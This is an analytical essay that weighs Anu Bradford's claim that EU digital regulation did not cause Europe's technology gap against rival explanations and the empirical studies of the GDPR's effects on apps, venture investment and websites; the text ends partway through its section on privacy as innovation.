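# Anu Bradford and the dispute over whether regulation explains Europe's technology gap

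## Why does Bradford deny that regulation caused Europe's technology gap?

Anu Bradford is a professor at Columbia Law School in New York. She specializes in EU law and trained in Helsinki and at Harvard. Her curriculum vitae (Bradford 2026) lists two books: *The Brussels Effect* (2020), on how the size of the EU's market spreads its rules abroad, and *Digital Empires* (2023), on the contest between governments to regulate technology.

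The European Union regulates technology companies more heavily than the United States does, and it has far fewer large ones of its own. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, Bradford (2024) attributes this gap to fragmented markets, shallow capital markets, punitive bankruptcy law and weak recruitment of foreign talent. She rejects the view, held by many politicians and executives and some scholars, that regulation caused it.

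### The laws and the gap

Bradford uses "digital regulation" to mean any law or enforcement action that targets technology companies or substantially affects how they operate. This can include general laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that the EU adopted in 2016 and applied from May 2018, covers every industry but most affects companies whose business depends on personal data. Antitrust law, the general law against abuse of market power, counts because the European Commission, the EU's executive, has used it repeatedly against online platforms.

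Newer laws regulate the technology sector directly. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 restricts how the largest platforms, or "gatekeepers", may treat rivals and users. The Digital Services Act, also from 2022, sets duties for platforms that carry other people's content. The AI Act of 2024 sets duties for AI systems according to their risk, with stricter duties for uses such as hiring, credit and policing.

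The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, and Section 230 of its Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields platforms from liability for what users post. Someone defamed in a Facebook post can sue the writer but not Facebook.

In 2024, Bradford illustrated the technology gap with figures from a February 2020 *Economist* article. European companies made up less than 4 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American companies 73 percent. Her newer counts show a similar gap. In a December 2024 summary for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, she noted that eleven of the top twenty companies on the 2023 *Forbes* list of the largest technology companies were American. Three were from the EU: the chip-machine maker ASML, the software company SAP, and the consultancy Accenture. Of the hundred most valuable private start-ups in January 2024,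 fourteen were European, and six of those were British. She wrote that American companies invested six times as much in AI as European companies.

### The case for blaming the rules

The trade-off view holds that stricter digital regulation necessarily reduces innovation. The usual explanation is that companies spend money and engineers' time on compliance that would otherwise go to research. In early 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told an international summit that the EU was "late to the race" in AI because of its digital rules, as The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* recounts. Even some of the EU's admirers accept the trade-off, but they think privacy and fair markets are worth the lost innovation.

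The most developed scholarly version of the argument that regulation caused the gap predates the GDPR and the EU laws that followed it. It appears in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014) by Anupam Chander, then a law professor at the University of California, Davis. The usual explanations for Silicon Valley's success are great universities and nearby venture capital (investment in young, risky companies in exchange for shares). Chander argues that these may explain why it outgrew other parts of the United States, but not why so few comparable hubs grew up abroad. He points instead to the law of the 1990s, when American legislators and judges reduced internet companies' liability for their users' wrongs, including copyright infringement, and left privacy largely to whatever the companies chose to promise.

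Chander asks the reader to imagine a venture capital firm in 2005, deciding whether to fund a money-losing start-up whose millions of users share photos and videos. If a court could hold the start-up liable for its users' piracy, or order it to check every upload, damages and legal fees might consume the whole investment. American law removed most of that risk at the stage when young companies most often fail for lack of cash. Loose privacy law also helped. Companies could earn more from advertising by learning more about each user, and they could release a new feature, watch the reaction, and withdraw it if the public objected.

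Chander argues that copyright and privacy law "hobbled" internet start-ups in Europe. He cites David Cameron, then British prime minister, who said Google's founders thought British copyright law was less friendly to a search engine than American law. This evidence is weak, since Chander himself notes that the quotation is disputed. Facebook's 2012 share registration is better evidence. It warned investors that the company might have less legal protection outside the United States. Google helped fund Chander's research and had an obvious stake in the conclusion, but the statutes and cases he compares are public, and he does not claim that law alone produced Silicon Valley.

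Tal Zarsky, a law professor at the University of Haifa, made a narrower argument about privacy. In a passage that Bradford quotes, Zarsky (2015) saw "an inescapable linkage" between the strength of privacy laws and innovation in information technology. He suggested that a world governed strictly by the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, the GDPR's predecessor, might have had no Facebook, Gmail or Amazon.

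A comparison of two regions that differ in many ways does little to justify the word "inescapable". It also doesn't show whether strict rules weakened the industry or a weak industry led to strict rules. Auer, a critic of EU regulation at the International Center for Law & Economics, thinks both happened and that the second effect matters as much as the first. Auer calls Europe's lack of a technology sector "perhaps the primary cause" of its rules, because legislators find successful foreign companies an easy target. If that is right, strict rules and a weak industry would occur together even if the rules did no harm.

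### Her objections, and how well they hold

Bradford's main objection is that the gap opened before the regulation blamed for it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1998, and Mark Zuckerberg started Facebook in 2004. The European Commission didn't open its first antitrust investigation into Google until 2010, and the GDPR came years later. Bradford argues that European founders worked under fairly light rules before that investigation, but still didn't build a company comparable to Google or Facebook.

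This is a good answer to anyone who blames the GDPR or the AI Act for the origin of the gap, but a poor one to Chander and Zarsky, who wrote before the GDPR existed and argued that the older European law was already too strict. Zarsky criticized the 1995 directive. Bradford correctly describes it as less protective than the GDPR, but it was still a general privacy law of a kind that the United States did not have. Chander relied heavily on copyright law, which Bradford leaves out of her account of the rules that applied before 2010, although the EU had passed a copyright directive in 2001.

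The timing also weakens Chander's explanation of America's lead. Apple, Microsoft and Amazon all existed before Congress passed Section 230. Chander limits his thesis to the internet companies that came later, so even if he is right, the legal reforms he cites help to explain Google and Facebook, but a good part of America's lead must have other causes.

The dates also concern only how the gap began. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, more than four years after the GDPR took effect, and by then European founders faced heavier rules than American ones. The AI Act was not yet law, so it cannot explain why ChatGPT was American. Bradford observes that American start-ups grow up in established clusters, where talent, money and know-how reinforce one another. She could reply that if an early lead compounds in this way, whatever caused the original gap also explains much of the later one. That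 is plausible, but regulation may still have made catching up harder.

Bradford's argument about dates depends partly on her claim that the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 "closely resembles" Section 230, since it spared platforms any general duty to monitor what users posted. If she is right, European platforms had much the same legal protection as American ones.

A decade earlier, Chander had found that the directive gave platforms much weaker protection than Section 230. Section 230 gives near-blanket immunity for wrongs that do not involve intellectual property. The directive protects only particular activities, such as hosting or passing on data. Search is not among them, though some member states added protection for it. The directive also allows member states to impose "duties of care" on platforms to detect and prevent certain illegal activities. It has no statutory procedure for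 notices and removals, so a company could not be sure when it knew enough about an illegal post to lose its protection. European courts could also issue injunctions against platforms more freely, a serious risk for a start-up that one court order could close.

Chander has the stronger argument about the law. The two regimes shared a principle, but investors could rely on it less safely in Europe. He shows that European law was riskier for young platforms, but his method cannot establish how much that mattered, because it does not measure how many platforms failed or never started as a result.

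Bradford also argues that EU laws are milder than their reputation suggests. The 27 member states bargain over each one, which tends to remove the extreme versions. Each law is also meant to make trade inside the EU easier. The GDPR, for example, protects privacy but also lets personal data move between member states under one set of rules. Critics attacked the AI Act both for going too far and for not going far enough.

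Bradford's argument about trade is stronger than her argument about bargaining. Without an EU law, companies may face a patchwork of national laws, and for a small firm that wants customers in ten countries, one strict rule can be cheaper to follow than ten lenient ones. A compromise between member states is milder than the most extreme proposal, but it can still be costly. And despite the member states' differences, the European Parliament passed the Digital Markets Act by 588 votes to 11, which Bradford herself cites as a sign of how widely Europe's parties agree on regulating markets.

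Her remaining objection is that EU regulators mostly pursue American companies. Before 2023 the Commission had ruled against Microsoft, Intel and Google, and obtained a settlement from Amazon. In 2025 the EU also fined Meta and Apple a combined €700 million, Google €2.95 billion and X €120 million, according to The Signal's *Dependencies have become liabilities* (2026). Few people think that these companies stopped innovating. Bradford doubts that rules which did not stifle their main targets could have stifled everyone else.

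But the targets are the companies best able to bear the cost. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a company needs the lawyers, the data audit and the redesigned software whether it has a thousand customers or a billion. Bradford reports an estimate that America's 500 largest companies spent an average of $16 million each to prepare for the GDPR. For a company with $10 billion in sales, that is 0.16 percent of a year's revenue. A start-up with $2 million in sales that spent only a hundredth as much would spend 8 percent of its revenue. The giants had also grown in their home market before the strict rules arrived, while a European start-up today must comply with the GDPR from its first customer. Bradford concedes that relative costs are higher for small companies, many of them European, and that the giants might have innovated even more without the rules.

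Her objection is more convincing for some laws than for others. A European start-up is not a gatekeeper, so the DMA's restrictions do not apply to it, and antitrust cases against Google may even help it reach customers. It is hard to see how those measures could have kept Europe's own companies small. The GDPR and the AI Act do apply to small companies, and Google's success does not show whether these laws have held those companies back.

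Zarsky reviewed Bradford's article in March 2025 for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend each other's work. He called her points about dates, the double purpose of EU laws and the American targets "particularly insightful", but added that each "can be countered". He also said his earlier position had suggested a "possible connection" between regulation and America's lead, which is a weaker claim than an inescapable connection.

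### Three claims of different strength

How far these objections carry depends on what they are meant to prove, and Bradford moves between claims of quite different strength.

Sometimes Bradford argues only that digital regulation does not *inevitably* reduce innovation. One counterexample is enough to establish this, and she has several. Google and Apple kept developing products under European rules. In the United States, the government's breakup of the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1984 is commonly thought to have helped make room for the internet industry. Her claim is secure, but few of her scholarly opponents need to deny it. She grants that their arguments are often "more nuanced, qualified, or context-specific" than the industry's, and Chander warned that what works in one country might fail in another. Her claim is a good reply to lobbyists and members of Congress who treat every new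 rule as a loss.

Bradford goes much further in the March 2024 draft of the article, where she writes that the causal link between strict regulation and a weak technology industry is "a perception, and not a reality". None of her objections supports this, because other causes may explain most of the gap while regulation explains some of it. The claim is also hard to reconcile with her own account of what the GDPR costs small companies. In the next paragraph of the draft, she retreats to denying only that regulation *alone* is to blame, and The Regulatory Review reports that she acknowledges digital regulation may sometimes impede innovation.

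Bradford's most important claim for policy is that regulation is not the *main* cause of the gap. Her objections partly support it. Given their dates, the GDPR and later laws are unlikely to have created America's lead, and the DMA and antitrust law seem unlikely to explain the weakness of Europe's own start-ups. But arguments about regulation alone cannot establish that other causes matter more. Bradford has to show that fragmented markets, scarce capital, harsh bankruptcy law and a lack of talent held Europe back more than its regulation did. She believes that these factors "likely" explain the gap or contribute significantly to it, but admits that the weight of each is not easy to measure.

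## What does she say holds Europe back instead, and do economists agree?

Bradford names four causes, which affect a company at different stages. Punitive bankruptcy laws deter people from starting a company. Immigration and tax rules limit whom it can hire. National borders inside the EU slow its growth, and shallow capital markets leave it short of money once it becomes expensive to run. She thinks each of these plainly hurts innovation, whereas privacy and antitrust law can help or harm it. Economists who have studied the technology gap accept much of this, but they disagree about which cause matters most, and some also blame regulation.

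### Twenty-seven markets

Software costs about as much to write for one million users as for a hundred million, so a large home market is a great advantage. An American start-up can sell across the whole country in one language and under broadly similar rules, while the EU has 24 official languages. Bradford points out that Amazon began by selling books in a country where demand for English-language books was high everywhere, whereas Europe's book market is divided by language.

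No law can remove that obstacle, but governments have created others. A company that stores goods in several EU countries must register for value-added tax (VAT) in each one. In a 2019 survey, more than 60 percent of European businesses called VAT procedures a significant or very significant obstacle to trading across the EU. France has its own requirements for software updates and warranties. Even when the EU passes a common law, national laws can still differ. The Commission took eleven governments to court because they had not fully written the 2019 copyright directive into their own law.

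According to a 2020 McKinsey study that Bradford cites, about 70 percent of European "unicorns" (private start-ups worth more than $1 billion) had to become global or partly global businesses, compared with 50 percent of American ones. The other American unicorns could grow large at home first.

Coatanlem and Coste (2024), in *Cost of Failure and Competitiveness in Disruptive Innovation*, a policy brief for Bocconi University, doubt that fragmentation matters so much. They argue that software has no transport costs and that Israel, Taiwan and South Korea built strong technology industries without a large home market. This is a fair objection for chips or telecom equipment, which businesses buy in much the same form everywhere. It is less convincing for online shops, media and payment services, which have to deal with each country's language, consumer law and taxes. Bradford's examples are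 strongest in those businesses.

### Money for the later rounds

European start-ups can often raise their initial funding but face a shortage later. Bradford reports that by the fourth and fifth major funding rounds, Europe's venture capital total falls by about half relative to America's.

She traces this to who invests. In the 1990s, institutions such as pension funds supplied between 56 and 76 percent of American venture capital but only 13 to 34 percent of Europe's, where cautious banks played a much larger part. American universities also have huge endowments to invest, while few European universities have anything similar. In the late 1970s the US government let pension funds take more risk, and by some estimates the money entrusted to venture capital funds increased tenfold in the early 1980s. European rules still largely keep pension funds out of such investments.

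The American pension reform is her best evidence that the supply of money matters, because it changed one rule in one country. But the personal computer industry also grew rapidly in those years, which gave investors more to invest in.

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, later reported the same shortage in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), which he wrote at the Commission's request. He put the EU's share of global venture capital fundraising at 5 percent, against 52 percent for the United States and 40 percent for China. He also found that American companies received 61 percent of global funding for AI start-ups and EU companies 6 percent.

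### The price of bankruptcy

Venture capital funds usually invest only after a founder has developed an idea. Until then, the money comes from savings, personal loans and relatives, so a failed company can bankrupt its founder. The law then determines how many years pass before the founder's remaining debts are cancelled and which possessions the founder may keep. American bankruptcy law also makes it easier for a failing company to keep operating while it renegotiates its debts, whereas European law more often leads to liquidation.

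Bradford relies here on the legal scholar John Armour, who did some of this work with Douglas Cumming. Armour compared the United States with ten European jurisdictions and found that European personal insolvency law was generally harsher. The harsher laws discouraged people from starting risky companies and made it harder for them to try again, which also reduced demand for venture capital.

Her other main source, a 2018 report from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), fits her argument less well than she suggests. It found that failure cost entrepreneurs least in the United States, Canada and Turkey, and most in the Czech Republic, Sweden, Portugal and several other European countries. But Sweden produced Spotify and Klarna, and Turkey has no technology industry comparable to America's.

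Bradford also cites evidence against the idea that lenient bankruptcy law encourages entrepreneurship. Ali Sadeghi and Ewald Kibler found no relationship between a Finnish bankruptcy reform and entrepreneurship. Geraldo Cerqueiro and María Fabiana Penas found that lenient law can hurt start-ups. A likely reason is that banks lend less, or charge more, when borrowers can keep more of their property after a default.

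A 2019 EU directive requires member states to give honest entrepreneurs a way to clear their debts within three years, so older comparisons of bankruptcy law probably overstate today's difference. Bankruptcy law has the weakest evidence of Bradford's four causes.

### Where talent goes

Immigrants founded or co-founded 55 percent of America's billion-dollar start-ups, according to a 2018 study that Bradford cites. Of the fifty North American AI start-ups that *Forbes* considered most promising in 2019, 66 percent had at least one first-generation immigrant founder. Most of those immigrant founders had come to the United States to study, so American universities help bring technology founders into the country.

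The EU has no single work visa that lets a foreign engineer move freely among all 27 countries. Its nearest equivalent, the Blue Card, had high salary thresholds, and countries interpreted its rules differently. The EU relaxed its conditions in 2021. Start-ups that cannot match Google's salaries offer employees stock options, the right to buy shares cheaply later, but many European tax systems make these less attractive. In 2017, employees of American start-ups held up to 20 percent of available stock options, about double the European figure. European start-ups have since raised theirs to between 15 and 17 percent.

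Europe also loses people it has trained. Patrick and John Collison grew up in Ireland and founded the payments company Stripe in San Francisco. Ali Ghodsi left Sweden for a year at Berkeley and stayed to co-found the data company Databricks. One study found that 60 percent of the world's top AI researchers were at American institutions and 11 percent were at European ones.

Bradford admits that she has no directly comparable figures for immigrant founders in Europe. Emigration is also hard to treat as a separate cause, since founders move to where the customers and investors are. A better visa would not have kept the companies that left. Draghi found that 40 of the 147 unicorns founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, nearly all to the United States.

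### Draghi also blames regulation

Draghi shares most of Bradford's diagnosis. He recommends an EU-wide company form with common corporate and insolvency rules, and he wants institutional investors to invest more in innovative companies. But he also writes that "the EU's regulatory stance towards tech companies hampers innovation". He counted around 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. His main worry is the fixed cost of compliance, which larger and often foreign companies can afford more easily. He warns that young companies may choose not to operate in the EU at all.

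Draghi does disagree with Bradford here, although he does not measure how much innovation the rules prevented. A count of laws shows how complicated the system is but does not measure its economic cost. He also wants the EU to exempt small companies from rules that only large ones can comply with, a remedy that would suit both him and Bradford.

### The cost of closing a failure

Coatanlem and Coste rank the cost of dismissing staff as the main cause, whereas Bradford mentions inflexible labor law only as a further factor after her main four. Coatanlem and Coste point out that large companies do most technology research and that most ambitious projects fail. A company therefore needs to end failed projects cheaply and hire different people for the next attempt.

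A simple version of their calculation shows how much the cost of closing failed projects could matter. Suppose a project costs 100 and succeeds one time in five, so a company has to spend 500 to expect one success. If closing each of the four failures costs 10, the success must bring in 540 for the company to break even. If closing each one costs 60, the success must bring in 740, or 37 percent more.

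The difference is much smaller for safer projects. If four in five succeed, each success must bring in 127.5 when closures are cheap and 140 when they are expensive, about 10 percent more. This would help explain why Europe does well in cars and aircraft, where products improve gradually, and poorly in software.

The closing costs of 10% and 60% of a business's revenue come from Coatanlem and Coste's own model. Their one-in-five success rate is less solid because it is based on their professional experience and conversations with executives.

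In *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity*, Coatanlem and Coste (2025) examined about 250 restructuring plans at listed companies and compared the cost per dismissed employee with the company's average salary. At the German chipmaker Infineon, for example, a plan to cut 500 jobs cost €140 million, or €280,000 per job, which was about 50 months' pay. The average was 31 months' pay in Germany, 38 in France and 52 in Italy, but only 7 in the United States and 3.3 in Denmark.

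The exact numbers are uncertain. The Italian average is well above what the authors had seen in business, and several Danish companies reported no cost, which lowered Denmark's average. A foundation Coste belongs to also supported the research. But none of this seems enough to explain the wide gap between Germany and the United States.

There is some independent evidence that these costs affect innovation. Rachel Griffith and Gareth Macartney, whose 2014 study Coatanlem and Coste cite, found that strong employment protection can increase minor innovations but reduce radical ones. Multinational companies tended to put their most radical research in countries where it was easier to dismiss workers. Draghi also wrote that high restructuring costs put EU companies at a "huge disadvantage", but Coatanlem and Coste had already advised him, so his agreement adds little independent support.

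Denmark complicates the argument that dismissal costs are the main thing holding Europe back. It combines easy dismissal with generous support for the unemployed, a system known as "flexicurity", which Works in Progress' *Why Europe doesn’t have a Tesla* also recommends. Coatanlem and Coste report that private research spending rose sharply after Denmark adopted it. But Denmark has no company on Google's scale, so easy dismissal may encourage research without being enough to produce one. Bradford quotes a co-founder of the ticketing platform Billetto, who complained that a company based in Denmark quickly outgrows a home market half the size of London.

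### Is scarce capital a cause or a result?

Bradford treats the shortage of capital as a cause of the gap. Draghi thinks the shortage is partly a result of market fragmentation, which weakens companies' prospects, so they need and attract less money. Coatanlem and Coste think it results from the high cost of failure.

Investors' returns are a rough test of whether Europe's start-ups lack money. If Europe had plenty of promising start-ups and too little money, the few investors willing to fund them should earn unusually high returns. But returns have been poor. Coatanlem and Coste found that venture capital funds started between 1998 and 2022 had an average median return of 4.38 percent a year in Europe, compared with 9.43 percent in the United States.

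They had predicted a gap of about four points from dismissal costs alone. A large company will pay less for a start-up if it may later have to dismiss the staff at great expense, and venture capital funds depend on such sales. Silicon Continent's *Failure Costs* concludes that European investors are cautious for good reason, not because they lack experience or have the wrong culture.

The close match does not show that dismissal costs are responsible. A fragmented market or burdensome regulation would lower returns too, and the figures for the two continents come from different databases. Scarce capital can also cause low returns. If a promising company cannot raise a large fourth round, its early investors may have to sell it cheaply. Scarce capital and low returns probably reinforce each other, but the low returns still weaken Bradford's case because they suggest that more pension money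 would achieve little unless European companies also became more profitable. American investors' behavior also suggests this. Bradford notes that their investment in European ventures tripled between 2020 and 2021, to $83 billion, as they came to see better prospects there.

### Can fragmentation be separated from regulation?

Bradford argues that Europe's problem is too many different rules, not strict ones. She says that without the GDPR, the AI Act and the other EU laws, companies would face 27 national versions of each.

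Her argument that EU laws prevent a patchwork of national ones is convincing for privacy, because European countries already had their own privacy laws. It is more speculative for AI, because when the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it could only predict that national laws would otherwise follow. Some governments might have passed nothing for years. Her argument also supports having a single law more than having a strict one, since a single lenient law would prevent the patchwork just as well.

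An EU-wide law does not guarantee uniform rules either. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, and Maria Koomen, a technology analyst, counted 171 EU digital laws in *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (2026), enforced by 315 bodies under 597 overlapping mandates. No company answers to all 315, but TikTok's system for recommending videos alone falls under four EU laws with different regulators. Enforcement also varies between countries. In 2024 German authorities issued 416 data protection fines and Italy's issued 140, while a dozen countries issued fewer than ten each. Zenner and Koomen want stronger central enforcement rather than fewer laws.

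Bertin Martens, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, attributes the late arrival of several advanced AI models in the EU to fragmented authority, not to the cost of compliance. In *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2025), he writes that the models arrived nearly a year late because Europe's 27 national data protection authorities disagreed about whether companies could train AI on public social media posts.

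This supports Bradford's view that inconsistency is the problem. But the authorities had something to disagree about only because the GDPR restricts how companies may use personal data. Either a looser law or a single regulator that answered quickly would have avoided the delay. Fragmentation and regulation are easy to separate in VAT or pension rules, but under the GDPR each makes the other worse.

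### How far the reforms have come

By late 2026 the EU had started work on most of these problems but had finished little of that work. The Commission had announced more than 400 initiatives since December 2024, almost half of them on prosperity and competitiveness, according to *The policy priorities of the von der Leyen II Commission* (2026) from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS).

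The most direct answer to fragmentation is EU Inc, an optional company form that would be valid in every member state. National governments agreed on their negotiating position on October 23, 2026 (Council of the EU, *EU Inc*, 2026), but still had to settle the final text with the Parliament. EU Inc could spare a growing company from learning a new company law in each country, but it would not by itself harmonize VAT or make dismissals cheaper.

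Capital market integration has moved slowly since the EU launched its Capital Markets Union in 2015. In December 2025 the Commission proposed EU-level supervision of the most important exchanges and other market infrastructure. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on insolvency in November 2025, but it mainly concerns how creditors recover assets and how failing businesses change hands. Founders gained more from the 2019 insolvency directive. A proposed European Innovation Act, meant to help companies turn research into products, was not yet law.

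The EU has moved faster on regulation, the cause Bradford rejects, than on the causes she proposes, and has already postponed some of the AI Act's heaviest duties. In *Simplifying EU digital laws for competitiveness*, a briefing from the European Parliament's researchers, Marcelin (2025) warned that simpler digital laws may not be enough to increase innovation.

Europe also plans to build seven AI "gigafactories", large computing centers, for about €30 billion, as Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). These address a shortage of computing power, which is not among Bradford's four causes. For scale, the American AI company Anthropic alone has disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*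 (2026). The two figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's covers all its disclosed commitments rather than the cost of particular sites.

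## How much innovation have Europe's digital rules cost?

Most of the evidence concerns the GDPR. It took effect on May 25, 2018, so economists can compare the months before and after. Several teams found less investment and fewer new products afterward. Bradford accepts some of these findings but disputes what they mean.

### How rules slow innovation, and how they can encourage it

Compliance can take a lot of staff time. Google reported spending "hundreds of years of human time" preparing for the GDPR. Privacy rules can also deprive a company of data. An AI start-up with few customers has little data of its own and has to get more from others, which the GDPR makes harder and more expensive.

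Uncertainty adds to the cost. In 2018 start-ups often couldn't tell whether they needed a user's consent or could rely on what the GDPR calls a "legitimate interest". Some hoped to copy the large platforms, but many platforms announced their own plans only around the day the law took effect, according to Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*

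Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued that regulation can also increase innovation. Under the Porter hypothesis, a rule forces a company to redesign its product or process, and the redesign may save money or win customers. The company is better off if those gains exceed the cost of compliance. New companies may also enter the market with products designed to meet the rule.

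Zach Meyers and Alexandre de Streel argue that a rule encourages innovation only if companies have a realistic alternative technology or business model. Otherwise, it just makes the existing business more expensive. They make this argument in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, which CERRE, a membership-based think tank in Brussels, published in September 2026.

This condition is easier to meet in environmental law, the subject of much of the research on Porter's idea. A factory required to cut waste may save on raw materials. An advertising company required to collect less data saves little, so it gains only if customers will pay for privacy or trust it more. Microsoft told the US government in 2014 that American companies would find it harder to keep customers' trust without strong privacy rules. But Microsoft didn't depend on targeted advertising, so such rules would cost it less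 than they would cost Google or Meta.

### Apple's tracking prompt

Bradford also uses a broader definition of innovation than most critics of regulation do. She borrows it from the legal scholar Richard Stewart, who in 1981 distinguished market innovation, which produces benefits a company can sell, from social innovation, which produces benefits it can't sell, such as cleaner air. A rule can reduce market innovation while increasing social innovation, and sometimes one new product provides both kinds of benefit.

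Her example is the privacy prompt that Apple added to iPhones in April 2021, which asks users whether an app may track them. In early figures, 96 percent of American users opted out. In February 2022 Meta disclosed that the change would cost it billions of dollars a year, and its share price fell by 26 percent. Apple could still use data from its own devices, and its advertising revenue rose sharply.

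However, the prompt is weak evidence that regulation causes such innovation. The Regulatory Review presents it as a response to the GDPR, but Bradford herself describes Apple's privacy practices as partly a deliberate business strategy. Apple introduced the prompt three years after the GDPR took effect and offered it to Americans, whom the law does not protect. Apple also profited partly by restricting a competitor's access to data.

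### The missing apps

The most dramatic estimate of the GDPR's cost comes from Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They followed 4.1 million apps on Google Play from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2 percent. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed.

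Janßen and colleagues could not find a suitable group of apps unaffected by the GDPR to compare with these apps. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1 percent of apps by EU developers disappeared. In six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan, the figure ranged from 37.7 to 50 percent. The researchers concluded that the GDPR had affected apps worldwide, but something else may have been removing apps everywhere.

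Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns of the University of Oxford argued for the second explanation in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022), noting that Google was purging outdated and low-quality apps at the time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which was already shrinking, lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law took effect.

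Google's purge of its app store is a strong reason to doubt the figure for disappearing apps. Janßen and colleagues noted that apps requesting sensitive data were almost twice as likely to leave within a quarter, and that departing apps had received fewer updates. But Google was removing outdated apps and apps that accessed sensitive data without a privacy policy, so the purge could explain both patterns.

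The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because it was about as large on Apple's store, where Google's purge had no effect. The fall began before May 2018, which Janßen and colleagues attribute to developers anticipating the law. A maturing app market could have produced the same decline, and it is hard to separate the two explanations without an unaffected group for comparison.

Bradford replies in a footnote that more apps do not always mean more innovation, since some are probably copycats. The data support this for the apps that left, which accounted for only about 3.3 percent of usage, but not for the apps that never arrived. If those had been mostly worthless, the number of successful new apps would have barely changed, but the number reaching 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent. Copycat apps can become popular too, but they are unlikely to account for all of this loss.

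### Venture capital

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman had a better comparison, because most American start-ups were less exposed to the GDPR than European ones. They subtracted the change in the number of American venture capital deals from the change in the EU, which removes the effect of a worldwide boom or slump. After the GDPR took effect, monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1 percent relative to the United States, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results.

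The fall was larger, at about 31 percent, for start-ups that relied on data, which makes the GDPR a more plausible cause than a general European slowdown. But investment in European start-ups focused on privacy and security rose by 50 percent, according to IAPP's *Academic report*.

The data end in April 2019, less than a year after the GDPR took effect, and the effect was strongest in the first six months, so the study cannot show whether the loss was permanent. Critics have sometimes overstated the study's findings. ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025) cites *The Constitution of Innovation*, a 2025 reform proposal by the economists Luis Garicano and Bengt Holmström and the law professor Nicolas Petit. The figure appears to come from the 2021 study, which found a 26 percent fall in the number of deals, not in the amount invested.

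In later research, Jia and colleagues found that EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.63 percent relative to deals in the United States. The 12.98 percent fall in deals by EU investors was not statistically significant. Deals that combined American and European investors became about 37 percent more likely. American investors seem to have relied more on European partners who knew the local rules.

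In a later version of the paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also compared industries that depend heavily on personal data with those that do not. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by a relative 19.2 percent. This is the best evidence that the GDPR itself affected investment, because a general European downturn would have affected the other industries too. But it concerns only one kind of deal, so it does not show that total funding fell by a fifth.

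If some American investors moved their money from Europe to start-ups at home, comparisons with the United States would exaggerate Europe's loss. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) also notes that American investors' retreat eventually eased. Jia, Jin and Wagman acknowledged financial support from Data Catalyst and the NET Institute in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), and Jia and Wagman acknowledged Data Catalyst again in 2025.

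### Websites and AI start-ups

Websites buy advertising, audience measurement and other services from outside suppliers, many of which process visitors' personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the suppliers of more than 27,000 popular websites. One week after the GDPR took effect, the websites' use of suppliers for EU visitors had fallen by 15 percent. Websites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, particularly Google and Facebook, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17 percent. Bradford cites this research and accepts that the GDPR may have strengthened the largest companies.

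By the end of 2018 both measures had returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, where concentration was still 6.3 percent higher. Websites had been adding suppliers for years, so a return to the old level could still mean lost growth. They may also have returned to their earlier practices because regulators issued no fines in this industry until late 2020. The use of privacy-tool suppliers more than doubled. Johnson and colleagues received money from the Marketing Science Institute, which has corporate members, and from a program at George Mason University.

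For AI companies, the evidence on costs is more direct but reveals less about innovation. Bessen, Impink and colleagues surveyed commercial AI start-ups for *GDPR and the Importance of Data to AI Startups* (2020). Those with customers in Europe were more likely to have created a job to handle the GDPR or moved resources to it. This confirms that compliance took effort, but not that companies launched fewer products. American start-ups with European customers also bore compliance costs, so these costs explain only part of any European disadvantage.

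Silicon Continent reports that two years after the GDPR, European companies stored 26 percent less data than American companies and had reduced their computing by 15 percent relative to them. Storing less personal data is one of the law's aims, and it hurts innovation only if companies would have made something useful from the data.

A 2021 study by Zhuo and co-authors, cited by Johnson and colleagues, found that the GDPR had no effect on connections between internet networks, although website suppliers account for little of that traffic. In his review for Jotwell, Zarsky called the research on the GDPR and innovation inconclusive. He noted that some studies found less innovation in cutting-edge projects but more in fields focused on compliance.

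Decarolis and Firullo are more negative in *Unlocking Growth*, a review of the economic research. They concluded that the GDPR had raised formal privacy standards at a "significant and uneven economic cost". Amazon, which has an obvious interest in looser rules, promotes their work in *GDPR's economic footprint* (2025), but their conclusion about venture capital agrees with the separate studies of investment.

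### Does privacy count as innovation?

Bradford weighs the GDPR's cost to small companies against the benefit of better privacy. She cites the legal scholar Julie Cohen, who argues that people need freedom from surveillance to think independently, and therefore to innovate.

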